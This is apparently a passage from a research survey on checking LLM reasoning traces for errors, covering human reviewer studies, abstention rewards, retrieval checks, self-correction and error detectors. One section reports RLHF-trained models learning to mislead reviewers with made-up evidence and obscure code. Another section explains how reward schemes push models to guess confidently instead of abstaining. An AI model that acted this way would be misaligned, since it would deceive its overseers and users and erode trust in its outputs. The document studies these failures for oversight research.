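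Nie and colleagues found that rewarding final answers cut the larger Qwen model's rate of supported answers from 90.1% to 81.8%, a substantial loss from a known starting model. Its answer score rose only from 69.3 to 69.9, about the size of the variation between runs, so the results don't clearly show that reasoning improved as support fell.

There is good evidence that reasoning models make more factual errors after some kinds of training and fewer after others. It is still unknown whether better reasoning itself makes models less factually reliable. Yu and colleagues suggest training copies of one model with different rewards, repeating each run several times, and counting hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions.

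### When guessing pays

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, it gains nothing by saying "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

Scoring the steps doesn't necessarily discourage guessing. Under Li and Ng's reward, a plain "I don't know" earns 0, the same as the false-date trace. If the model states both dates correctly and then declines to answer, it earns 0.67, the same as if it had given a wrong total. Guessing at the end therefore doesn't lower the reward and might add a point. The sentence scores discourage guessing only when the guess requires statements that the evidence contradicts.

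FaithRL gives −1 to every answer that isn't correct, which is reasonable when the passage always contains the answer but would be a poor rule when it doesn't. Human corrections can also omit examples of declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Joshi and colleagues' corrections had none because their annotators always supplied a correct answer.

However, step rewards don't always suppress caution. Jiao and colleagues describe a model that, before training, recommended a dose of morphine for a vomiting one-year-old, which would be dangerous. After training, it wrote that it was not certain and advised consulting a professional. This is far better, but it is one example, and the researchers didn't report how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

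The direct remedy is to reward abstention. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" gets *a*, a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *a*. If *a* is 0.3, it should decline a question it has a 20% chance of getting right. If *a* is 0.8, it should also decline one it has a 75% chance of getting right.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this trade-off, partly on mathematics problems. Moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The paper suggests the approach could reduce hallucination in everyday conversation, but results from mathematics are weak evidence for that.

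Another approach rewards refusal only when a question has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), "I don't know" earns 1 on an unanswerable problem and 0 on an answerable one. This teaches a model to notice missing information, but it doesn't reward the model for admitting what it doesn't know. The Eiffel Tower question has an answer, so a model that doesn't know the date still does better under this reward by guessing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains a model to name the missing information or ask for it after declining, so the user knows what to supply.

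*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before training and as unknown if it did not. The goal is for the trained model to keep answering known questions and decline unknown ones. A question the model answered correctly by guessing also counts as known, which matters most for yes-or-no questions such as those in StrategyQA, where a model with no relevant knowledge would be right about half the time.

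## Can people reliably find and fix the errors?

People miss many errors even when they are looking for them, and they also mark correct steps as wrong. University students checking solutions to primary-school maths problems missed 18% to 29% of the faulty solutions, and clinicians accepted more than half of the flawed answers to a set of hard medical questions. Trace edits and human step labels both depend on people judging whether the reasoning is right. Many experiments on corrections avoided this problem by giving the reviewer the right answer.

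### Searching for a planted error

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better display helps people check a model's reasoning. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who built Deep Interaction.) They analysed the work of 125 students who had all taken a maths course beyond high school. Each student checked ten GSM8K solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a hallucination. Students judged whether each solution was right and named the faulty step if they thought it was wrong.

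Each student saw one of four formats. The baseline was plain text. Interactive text showed one highlighted step at a time. Interactive code showed each step as a line of a simple program, and interactive graph drew the quantities as boxes joined by arrows. All three interactive formats also put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Right verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
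|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format had a statistically significant advantage over plain text on verdicts and on locating the error, but the differences in time were not significant. The paper prints the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, locations and times, which is almost certainly a copying error. It reports separate values for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

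The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called all ten wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average, so a display could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. Locating the error is a better test because students can't identify the faulty step through suspicion alone. On that test, the graph's lead over plain text was larger, at 19 points.

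Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how often people reject sound work. It doesn't show which feature of the displays helped, because the three interactive formats shared most of their features and didn't differ significantly from one another. The format made no significant difference for any single type of error, including hallucinations.

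### Highlights that make wrong answers look right

Coloured highlighting can mislead people. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts wherever the answer used them. Software turned the marks into coloured highlights. This "highlighted chain of thought" raised the models' own accuracy by two to three percentage points on most groups of tasks.

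To test how highlights affect readers, the researchers had 63 students check ten answers each, with a limit of two minutes per answer. The questions involved arithmetic or reading a passage, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same text without them.

| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
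| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Students with highlights worked faster and accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. Results varied widely between students. By a rough calculation from the reported spreads, which assumes two groups of similar size, highlights lowered accuracy on wrong answers by about 2.6 standard errors and raised it on right answers by about 0.9, so the evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit.

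Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights raise the share of correct verdicts when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But this measure can improve while more errors get through. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right:

| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 10 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
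| Right answers rejected, of 90 | 19.1 | 14.0 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 78.2 | 81.5 |

Accepting every answer without reading it would give 90 correct verdicts but catch no errors. In both columns, nearly three quarters of the answers that students reject are correct.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues set no time limit, combined the colours with other aids, and showed students mostly wrong solutions. A highlight shows that a step uses a fact from the question, and a hurried reader may take this to mean that the step uses the fact correctly.

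### How closely reviewers agree

If two careful people label the same step differently, at least one label is wrong or the instructions are unclear. Simple percentages of agreement can look better than they should, because most steps are right and two people who rarely object will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases where the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share where they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

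Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 steps as wrong, and five of those steps are the same. They agree on these five and on the 85 steps that both call right, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Despite 90 per cent agreement overall, half of the steps that each person marks as wrong are ones the other calls right.

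For their survey, Yu and colleagues had two laboratory members independently label 334 steps in 48 traces. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.653 for unsupported premises, 0.730 for invalid inferences and 0.858 for the reuse of earlier errors. In 41 of the 48 traces, they agreed on where the first error was or that there was none.

The lowest figure is for premises, which is expected if judging a factual step requires evidence from outside the trace. In Tyen and colleagues' tasks, where the question contained everything needed, annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake. But we can learn very little from two annotators. The order of the three kappas might reflect the habits of this pair, who work in the same laboratory and may share ideas about what counts as support. The 41 out of 48 is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 93%. The traces also came already divided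 into steps, which removed one source of disagreement. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, as when both accept a step that says the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1887 because they share that false belief.

### What experts miss

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of long answers in which specialists marked or checked the errors. The fields include medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a formal grammar.

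The experts worked slowly and with help. For 319 medical exam questions, two clinicians each chose their own answer and assessed GPT-4's explanation without seeing the answer key. They could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Specialists in surgery, law and Lojban went through model-written arguments sentence by sentence, marking anything illogical, untrue or misleading and explaining why. Some asked colleagues for a second opinion. Programmers had to support their verdict on each program with test cases.

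Twenty experts, 17 of them with PhDs, checked correct science solutions and reworked flawed ones so that the errors would fool a non-specialist. In mathematics, GPT-4 inserted errors into solutions written by experts, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

Recchia and colleagues then measured how well other experts did against these reference judgements. For programs, they compared the second annotator with the first.

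| Material | Kappa between the original annotators | Flawed items accepted | Sound items rejected | Same error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.93 | 2% | 1% | not tested |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.66 | 13% | 1% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.58 | 10% | 9% | 85% |
| Sentences about law | 0.51 to 0.53 | 18% | 4% | 59% |
| Hard medical questions | 0.51 | 56% | 8% | 34% |

Agreement was highest for programs, which annotators can run. It was lower for surgery and law, where a reviewer needs outside knowledge and judgement. This fits the pattern in Yu and colleagues' labels, but the table doesn't separate the kind of material from its difficulty. The researchers deliberately chose medical questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. Many of the clinicians trained in Britain, while the questions follow American practice, so some of their answers counted as mistakes may be differences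 of opinion. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key, and the researchers excluded these questions from the results.

The sentence results also make people look more reliable than they are, because they exclude sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed and because the surgery figures come from a majority vote of three experts.

Experts often noticed that something was wrong without naming the same fault as the reference. In law, they rejected 82% of the flawed sentences but gave the same reason as the reference for only 59%. Reviewers can label a step correctly for the wrong reason, so this mismatch matters more when they edit the trace and have to know what to write instead.

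People found it hardest to agree on errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion, like the Eiffel Tower trace, whose errors cancel out. When an argument about a program gave the correct verdict for flawed reasons, usually only one of the two programmers noticed any flaw. The second programmer named the same flaw as the first only 26% of the time.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Rejecting a sound step does more damage when the reviewer can also rewrite it. The rates above suggest how often this might happen. Experts rejected 1% to 9% of sound items, and students working under time pressure without highlights rejected 21% of right answers. Reviewers might rewrite sound steps less often than they reject them, because some would find on a second look that they couldn't improve the step.

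The effect of a bad edit also depends on whether the model follows it. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model adopted about half of the false statements planted in correct traces. *Deep Interaction* warns that a model may go on to justify such a mistake. A system that makes models follow good corrections more reliably will probably do the same for bad ones.

By the net-effect formula, review could raise or lower the error rate, depending on how often edits fix wrong answers. Suppose the students without highlights review a model that gets 10% of answers wrong. They reject 72% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones, then edit each trace they have rejected. At the rates in Lu and colleagues' experiment, an edit fixes a wrong answer 22.5% of the time and spoils a right one 20% of the time. For every hundred answers, review then fixes 1.6 and spoils 3.8, and the error rate rises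 to about 12%. If an edit instead fixes a wrong answer 80% of the time, the low end of what Polat and colleagues found when software supplied the exact value, review fixes 5.8 and still spoils 3.8, and the error rate falls to about 8%.

These figures come from unrelated tasks, and the calculation assumes that everyone who rejects a correct answer writes a false edit. Still, the same reviewers can help or harm, depending on whether they supply the right fact.

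### Can training make errors harder to spot?

People also catch fewer errors when the errors are more convincing. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people approve of, or that a reward model predicts they would approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more persuasive.

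In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program written to solve a programming problem, and could run their own tests. The table shows how often these reviewers accepted the model's wrong outputs before and after its training.

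| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed after training. Reviewers put in at least as much effort, using the full three minutes on the story questions and slightly more time than before on the programs. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, a reviewer accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones passed reviewers' tests more often.

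In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question the cause of the earlier result. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories short during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to write convincing answers but can't learn to answer correctly.

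Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer language model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, the language model learned little, though it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. They report that Wen and colleagues consider the limited information part of the design, because real reviewers often can't read everything either.

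The human measurements are still valid, since reviewers did accept many more of the trained models' wrong outputs. It is much less clear that ordinary training would produce such outputs. Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding approval generally creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

The flawed setup also resembles a realistic mistake in labelling factual steps. If people label claims about obscure dates without looking them up, neither they nor a reward model trained on their labels can distinguish true dates from plausible false ones, so training would reward plausible dates whether or not they are true.

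### Trace length, fatigue and expertise

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' study used only short reasoning. Students took about 65 seconds to check four to seven steps of plain text, or roughly 9 to 16 seconds per step. At that pace, a 200-step trace would take half an hour to an hour to check. Factual steps could take far longer if the reviewer has to look each one up.

Experts are also more likely to raise a wrong objection when an argument is longer. The surgery arguments in *FindTheFlaws* average eleven sentences. If experts wrongly reject 8.5% of sound sentences and their mistakes are independent, they will wrongly reject at least one sentence in 62% of entirely sound arguments of that length.

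There is less evidence about fatigue. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure it, but they limited each student to ten solutions because earlier research had found that attention and accuracy decline over long checking tasks. For the same reason, they included only one correct solution, as a balanced set would have needed eighteen solutions. Their software recorded every verdict and its timing, so it should be possible to compare early and late answers.

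*FindTheFlaws* accidentally tested whether warning clinicians about GPT-4's errors changes their answers to medical questions. From question 150 of 319 onward, the clinicians knew that GPT-4 had got only 20% of the set right. One clinician answered every question, and this person's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69.1% before the warning to 57.6% after it. The same clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%, whereas fatigue would have lowered it. The warning made no difference to the other clinicians as a group, who agreed with GPT-4 on 53.7% of questions before it and 54.1% after.

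Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will find errors, but its effect is hard to isolate. The students knew enough maths to check primary-school problems and still missed errors, which suggests a lapse of attention. In medicine, gaps in knowledge also limited reviewers. The nine clinicians who shared the second review each agreed with the answer key between 50.7% and 58.8% of the time. A doctor who had not yet registered tied for second, ahead of most of the fully licensed ones, though each clinician answered at most 70 questions.

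Wen and colleagues used only experienced reviewers and note that less capable or more capable ones might give different results. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give novices and specialists the same traces and count missed errors and wrong objections separately.

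## When is a person needed rather than an automatic check?

A person is needed when software has no calculation to repeat and no reliable source to consult, or when only the user knows what the question meant. Software can check for most other errors faster than a person can, though each kind of automatic check misses some.

| Kind of error | Automatic check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
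| Wrong calculation | Recalculate or run code | A correct calculation of the wrong thing |
| False or unsupported fact | Look it up | Facts the source lacks or gets wrong |
| Answer that changes between attempts | Sample several answers and vote | An error that most attempts share |
| Slip the model can recognise | Have the model review its work | Gaps in the model's knowledge |

In the Eiffel Tower example, neither a calculator nor an encyclopedia can determine whether the user wanted calendar years or completed years.

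According to *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), software can directly check many intermediate claims in mathematics, science, engineering and code, while other steps need broader interpretation. Even formal checks leave some work for people. Yu and colleagues point out that a program can pass every test and still fail a requirement that nobody tested. Software that translates a theorem into formal language may also correct the statement without flagging the change. The proof is then valid but concerns a different theorem, so someone has to compare the two versions.

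### Looking up doubtful facts

*Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for checking facts in reasoning traces. GPT-3 answers a question five times. If no answer gets a majority, which happened for about 40% of questions, the software edits the most consistent trace. GPT-3 turns each sentence of that trace into a question, the software searches for evidence, and GPT-3 writes a replacement sentence from the results. GPT-3 then answers the original question again from the edited trace.

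The wording of the search matters. Suppose a trace wrongly gives John Kennedy as the US president born on 4 August 1961. A search for Kennedy's birthday would return pages about the wrong man, so the system searches for the president born on that date.

The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop) and one set of claims to verify (Fever). For the last column, the software searched a few supplied paragraphs that included the necessary evidence.

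| Test | Five answers, no editing | Wikipedia | Google | Supplied paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, hard subset | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 56.8 |
| 2WikiMultihop | 27.7 | 33.1 | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Fever, hard subset | 52.0 | 53.6 | 53.9 | not tested |

Finding the right evidence was a large part of the problem on HotpotQA, but on 2WikiMultihop, GPT-3 got most questions wrong even when it had the evidence.

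Zhao and colleagues also had two volunteers compare the original and edited traces for 50 HotpotQA questions. The volunteers judged the edited trace more factually consistent 53% of the time and the original 17% of the time, and called the other 30% ties. Their kappa was only 0.25. If both gave the three verdicts at those overall rates, they agreed on about 55% of the questions, compared with the 40% expected by chance. The result favours editing but doesn't show how many false claims the original or edited traces contained.

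The volunteers used Google for every question and took about a minute and a half each. They were largely doing the same job as the software, but more slowly. A person adds more when the search finds nothing or finds sources that disagree. Chen and colleagues' diagnostic tool leaves the steps in those cases for the user to validate.

Newer systems check facts while the model is still reasoning. *CheckRLM* (2026) describes one that extracts the factual claims from each part of a reasoning trace, corrects them against retrieved text, and has the model continue from the corrected version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine language models with search, lists the limits of checking a draft by retrieval. The software can't correct a claim if its collection lacks the evidence, it may add an irrelevant source just to fill in a citation, and the check roughly doubles the time to answer.

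### Asking about each fact separately

A model can sometimes correct a false fact without searching. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the new answers.

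In one example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answers Chicago, and the final list omits her. On list questions like this, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly.

The method works best when the model can't see its draft while answering the questions, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's errors. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

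This experiment counted false claims, unlike most experiments on correcting traces. On the list questions, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the drop in right names relatively small, but it is more than a third.

Biographies lost less correct information. The researchers scored them with FActScore, which splits a biography into individual facts and uses a language model with retrieval to check each one. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and supported facts only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The researchers tested only directly stated facts, not errors in reasoning steps.

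Both 2023 methods are now mainly of historical interest because newer models make far fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system that pairs a fast model with a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows a rate of 3.7% for the reasoning model on FActScore, whereas 28.6% of the facts in the best Chain-of-Verification biographies were unsupported. The grading differs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

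According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, web access still lowers the newer model's hallucination rate, to 1.0% on FActScore. On LongFact, another test of long factual answers, the rate falls from 1.1% to 0.7% for questions about concepts and from 1.4% to 0.8% for questions about objects. At a rate of 1%, a person checking every claim would read about 99 true claims for each false one.

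### Can models now correct themselves?

Early results on self-review were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, without any outside information. Reitich's example of GPT-4 making its own answers worse comes from this study. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before review and after two rounds.

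| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | CommonsenseQA, before | CommonsenseQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7% with the key but fell sharply without it.

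They also compared voting with debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. Voting over nine answers raised this to 88.2%, while a debate that also used nine answers reached 83.0%. Sampling therefore works well against unstable answers but, like Cai and colleagues' entropy filter, misses errors the model makes every time.

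The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested 29 open models and found that self-review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on a reading test but only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 130 of its 270 wrong answers and changed 44 of its 1,049 right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was 92.5% accurate before review, corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. About half of its first reasoning traces had hit a length limit, so this isn't a clean test of finished reasoning.

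Self-review helps most where an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) includes logic problems in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These values can be very hard to find but are simple to check. Self-review removed about two thirds of the errors on these problems, averaged over five models, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 97% to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because it changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

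Models can get far on mathematical proofs by repeatedly reviewing their own work. In the procedure described in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a model drafts a proof, writes a report on its critical errors, unjustified claims and missing cases, and then repairs it. The model repeats the review and repair until the proof consistently passes or the budget runs out. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) introduced this approach, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with publicly available models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that a related system, Aletheia, extended it to research mathematics.

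Training can also improve self-review directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that can tell its good proofs from its flawed ones. Its proofs improved substantially as it was allowed more rounds of revision, up to seven. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to check solutions made it better at finding and fixing mistakes that researchers had planted in unfinished reasoning.

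Reasoning models already check some of their own steps without being prompted. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of recent steps and 6.1 checks of the final answer per trace. The checks of recent steps often corrected errors before they reached the answer. Checking after the first complete answer achieved less. In *First Try Matters* (2025), it took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the models' text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

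These successes apply only partly to facts. Self-review can correct a fact that the model learned and then misstated, as Chain-of-Verification does, but it can't supply one that the model never learned.

Self-review can also fail when the model has all the information it needs. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models reviewed their failures on an open-ended task whose rules included not copying existing test items. Their pass rates rose, but 85% of the reviewed attempts repeated the same kind of failure, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

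### What does a user's feedback add?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives the best recent estimate of how much people add to a model's self-review. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and from 26% to 53% for a small one (Qwen3-8B).

These figures come from real conversations in ShareLM, a public collection, and the users wrote the feedback themselves. One language model found the feedback, and another removed comments that reflected only a personal preference, such as a late request for a vegan recipe.

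The percentages are less certain than they look because a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue, and its agreement with human annotators on a small sample had a kappa of only 0.24. Its criterion was whether the revision addressed the user's feedback, which the model without feedback had not been given. A revision that followed a mistaken objection could therefore count as a success. The issues also concerned whole responses of many kinds, so the gain doesn't directly measure a drop in false claims.

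A second experiment had more reliable ground truth but no human feedback. Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into another model's answers to hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and also wrote the feedback. Human annotators agreed with the judge much more closely in this experiment, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers also varied how much the feedback revealed.

| Feedback | Large model, errors fixed | Small model, errors fixed |
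|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures for the small model, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback, but the pattern is the same. A warning alone helps a little, and supplying the correction helps much more. The large model needed less help because it found most of the planted errors on its own.

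The study also gives a reason not to leave all the judging to another model. For planted errors that the large model had fixed only with feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the fixed revision over the unfixed one just 54.6% of the time. When a model can't find an error by itself, a similar model may not recognise the correction either.

### Which steps should a person read?

Since people can't read every step of every long trace, software could pick out the suspicious steps. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. After each sentence, the classifier estimates the probability that the sentence introduced something false or unsupported. A second classifier estimates whether the reasoning so far depends on such errors. Both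 reuse numbers the model has already computed, so they can run while it writes.

On traces from Llama 3.1 8B, about 75% of the sentences that the first classifier flagged were wrong, so a reviewer would read about one sound step for every three errors. The ratio is this favorable partly because 39% of the steps in those traces were wrong. A better model would make far fewer errors, and the important measure would then be the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound steps that the classifier flags.

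Let *w* be the share of steps that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong steps the detector flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

sound steps read per error found = *f*(1 − *w*) / (*d*·*w*)

The published scores imply that *d* is about 0.70 and *f* about 0.15. The table applies those rates to 1,000 steps.

| Steps that are wrong | Errors flagged | Sound steps flagged | Sound steps read per error found |
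|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 273 | 92 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 70 | 135 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 7 | 149 | 21 |

When 1% of steps are wrong, a reviewer with no detector would read 99 sound steps for each error. The detector cuts this to 21 but misses three errors in ten. The figure of 21 assumes the reviewer recognises every flagged error. The students who checked plain-text solutions found only 66% of the faulty steps, and at that rate the reviewer would read 32 sound steps for each error found.

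A stricter threshold would give the reviewer less to read but miss more errors. If the detector flagged 2% of sound steps and 50% of wrong ones, the reviewer would read about four sound steps per error found but never see half of the errors. These examples assume that a detector works equally well when errors are rare. That is optimistic because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

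The detector is also weakest on early errors, where a correction could save the most work. It caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of a trace, compared with more than 80% in the last third. It is therefore more likely to miss an early false date, like the one in the Eiffel Tower trace, than a late mistake that builds on it.

The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, so customers of a commercial service can't use it unless the provider runs it. Claude 4.5 produced the training labels, and people checked a sample of them, so the method may have learned to miss the same errors that Claude misses.

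A flag also doesn't identify what is wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest selecting doubtful cases with a screen that takes little compute, settling what they can by calculation or retrieval, and sending the rest to an expert. With 1% of steps wrong, the detector in the table flags 156 of the 1,000. If calculation and retrieval settled 80% of those, a person would have about 31 left to read. Yu and colleagues want researchers to report that workload alongside the error rate, because a system can look very reliable by sending almost everything to a person.
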